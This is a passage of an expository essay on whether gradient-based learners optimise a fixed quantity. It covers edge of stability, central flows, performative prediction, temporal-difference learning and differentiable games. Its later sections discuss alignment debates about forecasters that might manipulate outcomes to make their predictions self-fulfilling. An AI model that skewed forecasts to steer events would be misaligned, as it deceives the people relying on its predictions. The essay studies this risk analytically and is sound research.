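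A single step on the full data set is exactly −η∇F, with no part due to Barrett and Dherin's penalty. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) makes explicit that the penalty appears only when the step is compared with gradient flow over the same time. The original loss therefore still passes the potential test exactly, while the modified loss better describes the smooth path through many steps. For small steps, the two descriptions are compatible.

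### The effect of sampling

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out the corresponding correction for stochastic gradient descent when it goes through m batches in random order, using each once. They averaged the result over all possible orders and found that the average hypothesis stays close to the gradient flow of

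F(w) + (η/4m) Σ‖∇F_k(w)‖²,

where F_k is the loss on batch k. The extra term penalises two things, the size of the full gradient and the disagreement between batches.

This correction can move the minimum. Suppose an archive holds one wet day and one dry day, and the designer counts the loss on the dry day three times, so the loss is lowest at a forecast of 0.25. With a step size of 0.1, the wet day takes a forecast p to 0.9p + 0.1 and the dry day takes it to 0.7p. Averaged over the two possible orders, one pass takes p to 0.63p + 0.085, so the average forecast settles at about 0.230. Under the formula of Smith and colleagues, the corrected loss is lowest at 0.233, which removes most of the gap between the original loss's minimum and the learner's average.

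The shift disappears if some hypothesis fits every case exactly, because every batch gradient is zero at that hypothesis. Noise can still affect which of many perfect hypotheses the learner reaches. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, added fresh random noise to the training labels at every step. They found that, near a hypothesis with zero training error, the learner behaves as if it had a penalty on how sensitive its outputs are to its weights. For the a × b program, this penalty is a² + b². The noise-free loss is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1, but the penalty is lowest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the noise pushes the learner along the curve toward one of these points.

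The formula for shuffled batches describes an average over orders, not any single run, and it requires the number of batches times the step size, m × η, to be small. A pass of 1,000 batches with a step size of 0.1 gives 100, and Smith and colleagues call the assumption extreme. They report that adding the penalty explicitly improves accuracy on new data when the step size is small, which suggests that the penalty matters in practice. At ordinary step sizes, however, the terms they left out may matter as much.

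### A potential that depends on the noise

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, made a bolder claim. They considered a learner that runs for so long that the probability of finding it at each hypothesis stops changing. They proved, under assumptions, that this steady-state distribution minimises

(average of Φ) − T × (entropy).

Φ is a potential, entropy measures how widely the distribution spreads, and T is the step size divided by twice the batch size. Without the entropy term, all the probability would sit at the lowest point of Φ. The single-number rain program shows this term's effect. With a step size of 0.1 and one day per batch, T is 0.05, and the theory predicts a bell curve around 0.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, the same fluctuation as before.

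Chaudhari and Soatto proved that Φ is the designers' loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Suppose the loss is ½(x² + y²) and the variance of the noise is four times greater along y than along x. The learner then spreads twice as far along y as along x, so the potential that describes where it spends its time is ½(x² + y²/4), which has the same minimum as the loss but rises more slowly along y.

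Uneven noise can also make the learner circulate. Suppose the loss has three times as much curvature along y as along x, and the noise tends to push x and y up together or down together. A push moves the learner out along the diagonal. The gradient then corrects y faster than x, so the learner tends to return along the x axis. Pushes in either direction therefore produce a clockwise loop. This motion follows the contours of Φ, so it doesn't lower Φ.

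In the image networks that Chaudhari and Soatto measured, the noise was so uneven that it was noticeable in only 0.3 to 2 percent of directions. They also trained a small network for 100,000 passes over shrunken images of digits and found slow periodic components in its path, which purely random jitter would not have produced. That fits circulation, though a slow drift along nearly flat directions could produce similar correlations.

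It is less clear how much the theorem adds. Chaudhari and Soatto define Φ as −T times the logarithm of the steady-state probability, so the learner must by definition spend most of its time where Φ is low. The quantity they prove always falls is T times a standard measure of the gap between the current distribution and the steady state. That measure never rises for any memoryless random process with a steady state, whether or not the process learns anything. The substantive claim is therefore that Φ can be computed from the loss and the noise alone. They give an explicit construction, but their two-dimensional demonstration starts from a chosen Φ and builds gradients to match it. They also assume that a unique steady state exists and that the circulating force neither spreads out nor converges anywhere. They acknowledge that engineers train deep networks for only a few passes.

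### The edge of stability

The descent inequality guarantees progress only while the step size η is below two divided by the largest curvature along the step. The *sharpness* S of a hypothesis is the largest curvature of the loss there in any direction. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and co-workers found that full-batch training of neural networks usually doesn't keep S below 2/η, even when it succeeds.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) follows a typical run of training an image network with a step size of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. The sharpness rose until it crossed this value around step 2,900. The weights then began to bounce from side to side along the sharpest direction, further each time, and the loss went up. But training did not diverge, and the sharpness dropped below 200 as the bouncing died down. For the rest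 of training, the sharpness stayed near the threshold, while the loss often rose over short stretches but fell over long ones. Researchers call this regime the *edge of stability*.

The a × b program shows why the sharpness drops. The sharpness at any of its minima is a² + b². At (2.85, 0.35) this is about 8.25, which is above the threshold of 8 for a step size of 0.25, so a learner that starts close to this minimum cannot settle there. Its error r changes sign and grows. But every step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², so larger errors bring the weights closer in size, which reduces the sharpness. Once the sharpness is low enough, the error shrinks and the program settles at a flatter minimum.

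The modified loss of Barrett and Dherin can't explain this, because it is also zero at (2.85, 0.35) and its flow would stop there. Cohen and colleagues found the same failure in networks. The modified flow was slightly more accurate than plain gradient flow while training was stable, but it failed at the edge of stability, where most of the discrepancy arises.

### Central flows

Cohen and colleagues stopped trying to follow each bounce and modelled the average path instead. Suppose the learner alternates between points at a distance x on either side of a centre, along the sharpest direction. The ordinary pushes toward the centre cancel over two steps. What remains, to second order in x, is

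∇F + ½x²∇S.

On average, the learner descends the loss and the sharpness together. Replacing x² with its average σ² gives the velocity of a smooth path, the *central flow*. Cohen and colleagues used the observation that sharpness stays near 2/η, and set σ² to the only value that keeps it there when the loss gradient alone would raise it.

The central flow descends the designers' loss, but it cannot enter the region where sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size. At the boundary, it drops the part of the gradient that would carry it across and follows the rest along the boundary. Doubling the step size halves the permitted sharpness, so training on the same loss with different step sizes can produce different networks.

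Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along the central flow, so the flow passes the Lyapunov test with the loss itself as the Lyapunov function. The loss measured during training is higher and more erratic, because the weights bounce between the walls of a valley while the central flow runs near its floor. The gap is predictable and, on average, equals the total variance of the bouncing divided by the step size.

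This account has passed demanding tests on six kinds of network. The central flow predicted the path of the weights, the variance of the bouncing and the smoothed loss curve, usually with small errors. The networks and data sets were small, because computing the flow takes a lot of computation. The predictions got worse with very large steps and after large spikes in the loss, and they got worse more often with cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification) than with squared error. The derivation is also informal, and nobody has explained why sharpness tends to rise.

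Later work models what the averaging leaves out. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds an equation for the size of the bouncing, which lets it reproduce the overshoot in sharpness when training first reaches the edge. It also notes that sharpness settles somewhat above 2/η when several directions reach the threshold. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), the threshold changes with momentum, batch size and any rescaling of the steps, so 2/η is the value for plain gradient descent on the full data.

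*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes a different kind of quantity, a function of two consecutive hypotheses w and w′ called the *edge coupling*:

F(w) + F(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η).

Setting the function's slope with respect to w to zero gives w′ = w − η∇F(w), which is the update rule. The slopes with respect to w and w′ are both zero only where gradient descent rests or alternates forever between two points. *Variational Structure at the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that the function depends on the step size η, because changing η moves the two-point cycles, though it leaves the resting points where they were.

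Gradient descent does not minimise the edge coupling. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, rewrite half of it in terms of the midpoint of the two hypotheses and half the displacement between them, δ. They show that rod flow, a smooth model of training, descends this function in the midpoint and ascends it in δ. For a loss of ½Sx², the part that involves δ is (S/2 − 1/η)δ². Ascent makes δ grow if S is above 2/η and shrink if it is below, which explains the threshold. The loss and the step size determine the function in advance, and it helps to predict training. But a process that descends in some directions and ascends in others need not lower the function, so "optimisation" describes it only loosely.

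### What adaptive optimisers minimise

Most large models are trained with Adam or a relative of it, which adjusts each weight's step size during training. RMSProp is Adam without momentum, so it doesn't average past gradients to set its direction. It divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradient. Cohen and colleagues began with a simpler version that uses one step size for all weights.

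At the edge of stability, this shared step size adjusts itself to 2/S on average. If the steps are too large, the weights bounce, the gradients grow, and the running average cuts the steps back. The average velocity is then

−(2/S)(∇F + ½σ²∇S).

The step size no longer depends on the designer's learning rate η, which now affects only σ², the strength of the sharpness penalty. Raising η can therefore slow training at first and speed it up later, after the penalty has moved the learner to flatter regions where larger steps are stable.

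Whether such a learner minimises anything depends on σ². If the running average has no memory, σ² is about η²/4, a constant. The expression in brackets is then the gradient of F + (η²/8)S, so this sum decreases along the averaged path. With memory, σ² varies between hypotheses, and the expression in brackets is in general not the gradient of any function. Cohen and colleagues remark that their flow for this optimiser is not a gradient flow and that no decreasing quantity is immediately apparent from it.

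Full RMSProp solves an optimisation problem, but mainly over step sizes. Cohen and colleagues show that, if the weights change slowly enough, the running averages settle at values that solve a convex problem. The resulting step sizes minimise the sum of their inverses plus 1/η² times the speed at which the loss would fall, subject to keeping training stable at the current hypothesis. The first term favours large steps, but the second favours slow progress, which no designer would want. When Cohen and colleagues removed the second term, the resulting step sizes would have lowered the loss faster. In the limit of a large η and a short memory, this term vanishes, and the averaged path again lowers a fixed sum, the loss plus η²/4 times the smallest total of inverse step sizes that keeps training stable.

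*On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends backward error analysis, the method Barrett and Dherin used, to Adam. Regis and Chewi derive central flows for Adam and its variant AdamW, and report that these flows track training both before and after it reaches the edge. Predicting Adam's path does not, however, identify a quantity that Adam lowers. The best-supported answer is that adaptive optimisers lower the loss plus a curvature penalty in certain limiting cases, and that nobody has established a single quantity they lower outside those cases.

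### Whether any path would fit

To a large extent, a quantity of this kind can be found for any learner. In the 1970s the mathematician Charles Conley proved that every continuous flow on a compact space has a continuous function that decreases along every path outside the flow's *chain-recurrent set*. For a network, "compact" means that the weights stay within a closed and bounded region. A hypothesis is in the chain-recurrent set if the learner can return to it by following the flow and making occasional jumps, no matter how small the jumps must be. The set includes all resting points and cycles, and Conley's function is constant on each separate piece of it.

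The theorem requires nothing that resembles learning. If an engineer made up an arbitrary continuous rule for moving the weights, with no data and no loss, it would still apply. So the mere existence of a quantity that falls during training is no evidence that training optimises anything. (The number of steps left before a learner settles was an earlier example of such a useless quantity.)

The theorem doesn't show that every learner lowers some continuous quantity, however. If a flow moves steadily round a circle, every point is recurrent, so Conley's function is constant and the flow lowers no continuous quantity. Chaudhari and Soatto's loops matter because the same can be true of learners that circulate.

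The claim that the learner optimises a different quantity is worth making only if that quantity meets three conditions. It must be defined in advance from things such as the loss, the data and the step size. It must be simpler than the learner's path, because a function that encodes the whole run only restates it. It must also predict new runs with other starting points or step sizes.

Barrett and Dherin's modified loss does well by this standard as long as steps are small. It adds one term to the loss, and theory fixes the coefficient at η/4, so nobody can adjust it afterwards to fit the run. Its predictions are therefore testable, and they fail at the edge of stability. Chaudhari and Soatto's potential does worst. It is simple to define, but it can't be used to predict a new run until someone computes it for a real network without first observing where training ends up.

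Central flows have the strongest record on prediction, since Cohen and colleagues tested them across networks and learning rates. Simulating one takes far more computation than the training it describes, but its rule is simply that the learner descends the loss while keeping sharpness at or below 2/η, where η is the step size. This success also narrows the disagreement with the first answer, because the quantity that falls is the designers' own loss, and the step size only limits where the learner can go. These results apply to training on the full data set, but large models are trained on small batches, and Cohen and colleagues list a central flow for that case as an open question.

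## The case that it optimises no fixed quantity

Both answers so far assume that the learner's outputs don't affect its data, but many published forecasts and deployed models change what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this *performative prediction* in their paper of that name. In their example, a bank that estimates a high risk of default charges the loan applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts also change where people drive. A learner that trains on the results of such predictions changes its own data whenever it updates.

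Under these conditions, gradient descent usually follows only part of the gradient of its loss. The argument for the third answer, that the learner optimises no fixed quantity, is that this part need not be the gradient of any function.

### A forecast that changes its own outcome

Suppose a website publishes a program's forecast p of the chance that each week's concert will sell out. A higher forecast makes people hurry to buy tickets, so the concert sells out with probability f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The website scores the program by squared error, (y − p)², where y is 1 if the concert sells out and 0 if it doesn't.

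If the program always published the same forecast p, its expected loss would be f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p², which simplifies to 0.30 − 0.1p. The loss is lowest at p = 1, where it is 0.20. That forecast is inaccurate, because it treats a sell-out as certain when concerts would sell out only 80 percent of the time.

Ordinary online gradient descent doesn't reach the forecast that minimises expected loss. After each concert, it computes the slope of (y − p)² treating y as fixed, which gives −2(y − p). This averages −2(f(p) − p), or p − 0.6. The program steps against the slope, so it settles around 0.6, where concerts sell out 60 percent of the time and the expected loss is 0.24. If it starts at 0.9, its expected loss rises from 0.21 to 0.24 as it learns. So the loss its designers wrote down, when it includes the forecast's influence on the outcome, is neither a potential nor a Lyapunov function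 for this program.

The true slope of 0.30 − 0.1p is −0.1 everywhere. The part that gradient descent leaves out, 0.5 − p, is the effect of the forecast on sales, so the program has a stop-gradient there even though nobody put one in. Treutlein and Hudson, in a 2023 post, write stop-gradients with an operator that returns a number unchanged but gives it a gradient of zero. They note that no mathematical function does this, so the operator is only a notation for which path to ignore. (Some other update rules, such as policy gradients, do register the forecast's influence.)

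Ordinary regret doesn't measure the program's avoidable loss. When the program stays at 0.6, the best fixed forecast for the concerts that took place is also 0.6, so regret per concert tends to zero. Policy regret compares the program's loss with the loss from always forecasting 1, using the outcomes that those forecasts would have produced. The difference is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04 per concert, however long the program runs.

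### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the two forecasts in this example with a loss that takes two hypotheses. Let L(a, b) be the expected loss of hypothesis b on the data that arise when people use hypothesis a. A hypothesis w is *performatively stable* if choosing b = w minimises L(w, b), so that retraining on the data w produces would return w. It is *performatively optimal* if it minimises L(w, w). For the concert program, 0.6 is stable and 1 is optimal.

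The stable forecast is also accurate, as it must be under any strictly proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if, when an event has probability q, only the forecast q gets the best expected score. Squared error is one such rule. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the stable predictions under such a rule are exactly the fixed points, those with f(p) = p. If the event's probability is held at f(p), only the forecast f(p) gets the best expected score, so p is stable exactly when p = f(p).

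When a forecast influences the outcome, the optimal forecast is usually inaccurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule there is some function f from forecasts to resulting probabilities whose only fixed point scores worse than another forecast. In simulations with five possible outcomes and linear reactions, the average distance between the optimal forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore prefer learners that ignore their own influence. Such learners forecast honestly and don't choose among fixed points to improve their score, so a user may want a learner that doesn't minimise the loss.

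Whether a learner reaches a stable hypothesis depends on how much its hypothesis changes the data. Perdomo and colleagues call the data ε-sensitive if moving the hypothesis by some distance moves the distribution of the data by at most ε times as much. (They measure the distance between two distributions by how far probability would have to move to turn one into the other.) Suppose also that the loss is γ-strongly convex, which means that its curvature is at least γ everywhere, and that its gradient changes by at most β per unit of change in either the hypothesis or the data. If ε is less than γ/β, full retraining, which finds the exact minimum on the latest data each time, converges to a unique stable point. For the concert program, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds. Retraining from 0.9 gives 0.75, then 0.675, then 0.6375, halving the distance to the stable point of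 0.6 each time.

Retraining can fail if any of these conditions fails. In one example, an event is certain when the forecast is below 0.5 and impossible otherwise. No forecast is stable, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that small gradient steps converge, but under a stricter limit on ε, which the concert program narrowly exceeds. Treutlein and Hudson show that, under mild smoothness conditions, small enough gradient steps that start near a fixed point converge to it if the slope of f there is less than 1. Their result covers the concert program, where the slope is 0.5.

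This condition also helps predict which of several fixed points a learner will reach. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's forecast of a bank run, with f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The slope of f is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, but about 1.2 at 0.6. So gradient descent goes to 0.1 from any start below 0.6, and to 0.9 from any start above it. The squared-error loss is 0.09 at both of these forecasts, so it doesn't favour either. The lowest possible loss, 0.054, is at a forecast of 1, which the learner doesn't reach from any other start.

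If the influence is weak, the gap between stable and optimal hypotheses is small. Perdomo and colleagues bound it by 2Kε/γ, where K is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For the concert program, the bound is 0.5 and the actual gap is 0.4. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress that stable solutions can be far from optimal. They also give conditions under which L(w, w) is convex, so that a learner designed to minimise it could do so directly. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) show that retraining on data from earlier versions of the model as well as the latest one reaches stable points in a broader class of problems, but this does not make those points optimal.

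### Two forecasts that affect each other

The concert program still has a potential, as any learner with one adjustable number does. Its potential is ½(p − 0.6)², half the squared gap between the forecast and the frequency of sell-outs. Anyone who knows f can write down this potential in advance and use it to predict the outcome, so the program fits the second answer, that it optimises a different quantity. A counterexample to both answers needs a learner with at least two adjustable numbers.

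Suppose the website now forecasts two concerts on the same night, and let x and y be the distances of the two forecasts from 0.5. A high forecast for the second concert sends people to the first, while a high forecast for the first draws people away from the second. The chances of selling out are 0.5 + 0.4y and 0.5 − 0.4x. With outcomes fixed, the average slopes of the total squared error are

(2x − 0.8y, 2y + 0.8x).

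The influence of y on the first slope is −0.8, and the influence of x on the second is 0.8. They are not equal, so this program has no potential.

Like the earlier spiralling learner with the numbers a and b, the program still has a Lyapunov function, the squared distance x² + y². As the program moves continuously against these slopes, x² + y² changes at the rate −4(x² + y²), because the terms with 0.8 cancel. The forecasts spiral in to 0.5 and 0.5, where both are accurate. In this case, the total expected loss, counting all influence, is 0.5 + x² + y². The program therefore lowers its designers' loss to its minimum without following the gradient of that loss, and a defender of the first answer could fairly claim it as a success.

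Now let each forecast also encourage sales of its own concert, so that the chances are 0.5 + x + 0.4y and 0.5 + y − 0.4x. The average slopes become

(−0.8y, 0.8x).

The pair (x, y) now always moves at right angles to the line from the origin, so under continuous dynamics it circles forever. Starting from forecasts of 0.8 and 0.5, the program moves to 0.5 and 0.2, then 0.2 and 0.5, then 0.5 and 0.8, and back to the start. With a step size of 0.01, a circuit takes about 785 updates. As in the earlier circular flow, no function can fall strictly along this path.

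This program still passes the regret test. Over a full circuit, each concert sells out half the time, so the best fixed forecast in hindsight is 0.5 for both, with a total loss of 0.5 per night. The program's loss is 0.5 − x² − y², or 0.41, so it beats every fixed forecast even though its forecasts get no more accurate. Treutlein and Hudson use a stricter comparison, with an expert who knows the current probabilities. They prove that, for single yes-or-no forecasts and under continuity conditions, regret per round against such an expert goes to zero exactly when the average forecasting error does. The circling program's loss would be about 0.014 higher than such an expert's every night.

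The path is an exact circle only for infinitely small steps. In a real program, each finite step lands slightly outside the circle, and random sales add to the outward drift. Since the total loss is 0.5 − x² − y², the drift happens to lower it. But steps in random directions would drift outward too, and the drift per circuit shrinks in proportion to the step size, so the fall in loss is weak evidence of optimisation.

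### Temporal-difference learning

The concert examples depend on customers who react to forecasts. *Temporal-difference learning* can lack a potential even when the learner has no influence on the outside world. It is a widely used method in reinforcement learning for estimating the *value* of a state, which is the expected total of future rewards, with each later reward discounted by a factor γ per step. Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, describe the simplest version, TD(0). When the system moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, TD(0) computes the error

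δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the current estimate of value. It then changes the weights by the step size times δ times the gradient of V(s). The target, r + γV(s′), contains the learner's own estimate for the next state, which also depends on the weights. The update treats that estimate as a constant, which makes it a stop-gradient.

In 1993 Etienne Barnard proved that this update is not the gradient of any function, and *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) outlines the argument. If V is a weighted sum of features φ(s), which are numbers that describe the state, then component i of the update is δφᵢ(s), and its derivative with respect to weight j is (γφⱼ(s′) − φⱼ(s))φᵢ(s). If the update were a gradient, swapping i and j would leave this expression unchanged, but the swap changes it by γ(φⱼ(s′)φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(s′)φⱼ(s)), which is usually not zero.

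Even averaged over states, TD(0)'s update need not be the gradient of any fixed function. Suppose a system cycles through three states, from A to B to C and back to A, and the learner stores one value estimate for each. With γ = 0.9, raising the estimate for B by 1 raises A's average update by 0.3, because B follows A. Raising the estimate for A by 1 has no effect on B's update, because C follows B. These two effects would be equal if the update were a gradient. If the system moved between each pair of states equally often in both directions, the effects would match, and TD(0) would on average be gradient descent on a fixed function.

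Even without a potential, the average update brings the weights closer to their final value, provided that V is a weighted sum of features and states come up as often as the system visits them. Liu and Olshevsky explain why with what they call a *gradient splitting*. Let e be the difference between the current weights and the final ones, so that the average update is −Be for some matrix B. Any such matrix is the sum of a symmetric part A and an antisymmetric part, and the antisymmetric part contributes nothing to the product e·Be. Progress toward the final weights is therefore the same as it would be under gradient descent with A in place of B. The function that this gradient descent would lower is

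(1 − γ) × (average squared error) + (γ/2) × (average squared change in error between successive states),

where "error" is the difference between the current value estimate and the final one.

Liu and Olshevsky conclude that TD(0) on average attempts to minimise this function. Their argument guarantees something slightly different, that the squared distance to the final weights falls when steps are small. This distance is still an informative Lyapunov function, because the final weights solve an equation built from the rewards, the features and the system's movements. Under these conditions TD(0), like the first pair of concert forecasts, has no potential but does have a predictable endpoint.

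If the program updates states in other proportions, that guarantee no longer holds. In the best-known example, constructed by Leemon Baird, every reward is zero and the learner could represent the correct values exactly, yet its weights grow without limit. A smaller example shows how this can happen. The estimates for two states are w and 2w, the first state leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. With γ = 0.99, an update at the first state adds 0.98w times the step size, because the target is 1.98w and the estimate is w. An update at the second state subtracts 0.04w times the step size. If the program updates both states equally often, w grows by 0.47w times the step size on average. If it instead updated each state as the system visited it, nearly all updates would be at the second state, and w would shrink.

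Because this diverging learner has only one weight, it has a potential, −0.235w², which decreases as the estimates get worse. Calling that potential its objective would satisfy the definition but explain very little. Baird's learner has several weights, and his example shows that changing only how often a convergent learner updates each state can make it diverge.

### Games between learners

Similar circling occurs when two learners adjust to each other. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, and each has its own loss. In *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) study what happens when every player descends its own loss at the same time. They collect the players' slopes into one list and see no reason to expect this list to be the gradient of a single function.

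Like Liu and Olshevsky, they split the table that shows how each slope changes with each adjustable number into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. In most games, neither part is zero everywhere. If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, the game has a potential, and simultaneous descent is gradient descent on it. If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, they call the game *Hamiltonian*, after the equations of classical mechanics. The players' motion then conserves half the squared length of the list of slopes, much as a frictionless pendulum conserves energy.

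Both pairs of concert forecasts fit this analysis. The circling pair moves exactly as if one player were minimising −0.8xy over x while another minimised 0.8xy over y. Each player would be doing ordinary gradient descent, but together they would keep x² + y² constant. In the pair that spirals inward, the symmetric part is not zero and draws the forecasts toward the origin. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019), a fuller version of this work, describes potential games as exactly those where gradient descent converges. "Exactly" is too strong, because the inward spiral converges without a potential.

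Balduzzi and colleagues report that simultaneous descent failed completely in their basic test of a generative adversarial network, while an algorithm that corrects for the antisymmetric part converged rapidly. They also note that without a single objective, engineers can't measure progress by watching one number fall.

A critic could object that a game contains several learners, each with its own loss, and that nobody expected the combination to have a single loss. The objection is fair, although a program that keeps both networks' weights in one list and updates them together is still doing single-hypothesis local search. Temporal-difference learning is stronger evidence because its designers had only one goal, to estimate values correctly.

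### A separate objective for each decision

Demski's attempt to define myopia generalises this from players to decisions. A *generalised objective* gives each decision its own weights for the rewards, where f_n(i) is the weight of reward i in decision n. The objective is an ordinary weighted sum of rewards if every decision has the same weights, and Demski calls it myopic if they differ. In the extreme case, f_n(i) is 1 when i equals n and 0 otherwise, so only the immediate reward has any weight in each decision.

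Suppose a learner faces two decisions and two rewards. The first decision could give up 1 unit of the first reward to gain 3 units of the second, while the second decision affects only the second reward. Under extreme myopia, the learner refuses the trade at the first decision, and would do so however large the gain. A single weighted sum could reproduce that refusal only by giving the second reward a weight of zero. But at the second decision the learner does try to increase the second reward, so the weight would have to be positive. No single list of weights fits both decisions, which is why Demski holds that the learner optimises no single quantity.

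He proposes instead to treat the decisions as players in a game and look for an equilibrium, in which no decision could do better by its own weights given the others. This has two difficulties. A learner has to discover its situation as it goes, so its decisions can't be in equilibrium from the start. The decisions also must not bargain with one another, or they would accept trades like the one above and the objective would become an ordinary one again.

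Generalised objectives also cover only some stop-gradients, as Demski acknowledges. Forecasting 1 for the single concert improves the score for that same concert, so an agent that counted only immediate reward would choose 1, whereas gradient descent settles at 0.6. Time-based weights can exclude later rounds from the objective, but not one of two paths within the same round.

### Independent samples as an explanation

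Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, offered a simpler explanation in the comments on *Partial Agency*. He began with an ideal learner outside the universe that simulates all of history, adds up the reward at the end, improves the agent and repeats. It would account for every kind of influence. A real learner is inside the universe and has to learn from fragments of history, which its algorithm assumes are independent samples from a fixed source. In supervised learning, each fragment is one question with its answer, so the algorithm cannot represent the possibility that one answer affects the next question. In reinforcement learning, each fragment is an episode, so the algorithm ignores influence between episodes. On this view, the learner is optimising an ordinary objective under a false assumption, so there is no new kind of optimisation to define.

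This explains the concert program well. If sales were independent of the forecast, p − 0.6 would be the true slope wherever the frequency was f(p).

Demski agreed at first but came to think that independence was "a red herring". His counterexample was Solomonoff induction, an idealised learner that considers every computable hypothesis, favours simple ones and doesn't assume independent samples. Suppose one hypothesis manipulates events by making a worse prediction today that causes tomorrow to be easy to predict. A second hypothesis predicts as well as it can today and benefits equally from tomorrow's easy case. If each manipulation adds 0.1 to the first hypothesis's logarithmic loss, then after 50 repetitions the second hypothesis's weight relative to the first has grown by a factor of about 150. Eventually the manipulative hypothesis has too little weight to affect the published prediction.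 According to Demski, this happens because the learner scores each hypothesis without regard to how much influence it had when the prediction was made.

Shah later replied that he had meant independence only as a particularly clean case, not as the explanation of every case. He thought it more useful to distinguish accuracy as a means from accuracy as an end, since nobody wants to minimise the gap between beliefs and reality at any cost. Demski accepted that accuracy is a means to other goals, but maintained that the puzzle remains because training procedures still reward changing the prediction to match the data and not the reverse.

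Demski's example shows that Shah's explanation isn't general, but it reveals little about gradient descent, because Solomonoff induction keeps many hypotheses and gradient descent revises one. Temporal-difference learning also revises one, so it is a better test. Even if a program draws every transition independently from a fixed distribution, the three-state learner's average update is not the gradient of any function. Independent sampling therefore doesn't guarantee that an average update is a gradient. That depends on whether the update treats as constant something that changes with the hypothesis, such as a sales frequency or a value estimate.

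### Whether a frozen loss is enough

A defender of the first answer can reply that the learner still minimises its loss at each step, with the outcomes frozen as they were at the start of the step. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) interprets TD learning this way. The algorithm copies its current weights into the target, takes one gradient step on the resulting loss, and repeats. For performative prediction, the frozen loss is L(w, b), where w is fixed at the current hypothesis and b varies.

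The reply is correct about each step, as the concert program shows. At a forecast of 0.9, concerts sell out 75 percent of the time and the expected loss is 0.21. With a step size of 0.1, the average step lowers the forecast to 0.87. If the frequency stayed at 75 percent, the loss would fall to about 0.202. But the lower forecast reduces the frequency to 73.5 percent, which adds 0.011 to the loss and brings it to 0.213.

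Lowering a frozen function at each step is trivial on its own, because any rule that moves the learner from w to w − ηv(w), where v is an arbitrary list of numbers that depends on w, takes exactly a gradient step on the function ½‖b − w + v(w)‖², with b as the variable and w frozen. The defender's claim has content only because the frozen loss is the one the designers chose.

That content helps find where a learner can rest. A smooth learner can rest only where the slope of its frozen loss is zero, and for a convex loss with no limits on the weights, those points are exactly the stable hypotheses. Together with a condition such as ε < γ/β, this lets an observer predict where retraining will end before it starts. But the frozen loss doesn't determine whether the learner will get there. The two pairs of concert forecasts have the same resting point, 0.5 and 0.5, and their frozen losses have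 the same shape, a round bowl centred on the current chances of selling out. One pair settles and the other circles because the centre of the bowl moves differently as the forecasts change. An observer who knows only the frozen loss cannot tell how the centre will move.

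## How the update assigns credit

The concert program settled at 0.6 because its update treated the outcome as fixed. Some other learners that keep a single hypothesis use updates that account for how the forecast changes sales. Whether a single-hypothesis learner lowers its designers' loss therefore depends on how its update assigns credit. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski defines credit assignment as the problem of turning feedback about results into improvements to a strategy.

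### Finnveden and Maxwell

In October 2019, John Maxwell and Demski disagreed on the AI Alignment Forum about whether a forecasting machine would come to seek self-fulfilling forecasts. Responding to Demski's story about such a machine, Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that it wouldn't by default. He compared the search for a self-fulfilling forecast to the work of a stock analyst who thinks a share is overvalued, realises that investors will sell if he says so, and looks for a column that will still be true after they have read it. Ordinary prediction doesn't include this extra search.

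Lukas Finnveden replied in the comments that training would find such forecasts anyway. He argued that if stochastic gradient descent happened to find a model that reasoned correctly about its own influence, the model's predictions would come true and training would select it. Maxwell answered that stochastic gradient descent searches only for weights that minimise the loss on a given set of situations and outcomes, so a forecast's effect on future data does not influence the search.

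Finnveden then worked out why they disagreed. Maxwell was imagining offline learning, in which the outcomes are already recorded, while Finnveden was imagining a machine that publishes a forecast, waits, and updates on what happens. Maxwell said this sounded more like reinforcement learning, and later conceded that he had been thinking of supervised learning.

The distinction between offline and online learning explains much of their disagreement, but not all of it. The concert program learns online, from outcomes it has influenced, yet its updates still don't account for that influence. Finnveden had noted that stochastic gradient descent computes its gradient as if the data stayed constant. To avoid this complication, he asked about a cruder learner that "just made a random change proportional to how wrong it was". Maxwell thought this sounded a lot like stochastic gradient descent. Finnveden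 replied that his learner's changes wouldn't follow the gradient, but he didn't work out where they would lead.

### Three update rules on one forecast

The concert program is simple enough that we can answer Finnveden's question for it. Its expected loss at a published forecast of p is 0.30 − 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 1, although the only accurate forecast is 0.6.

**Frozen outcomes.** The original rule holds the outcome fixed and settles around 0.6.

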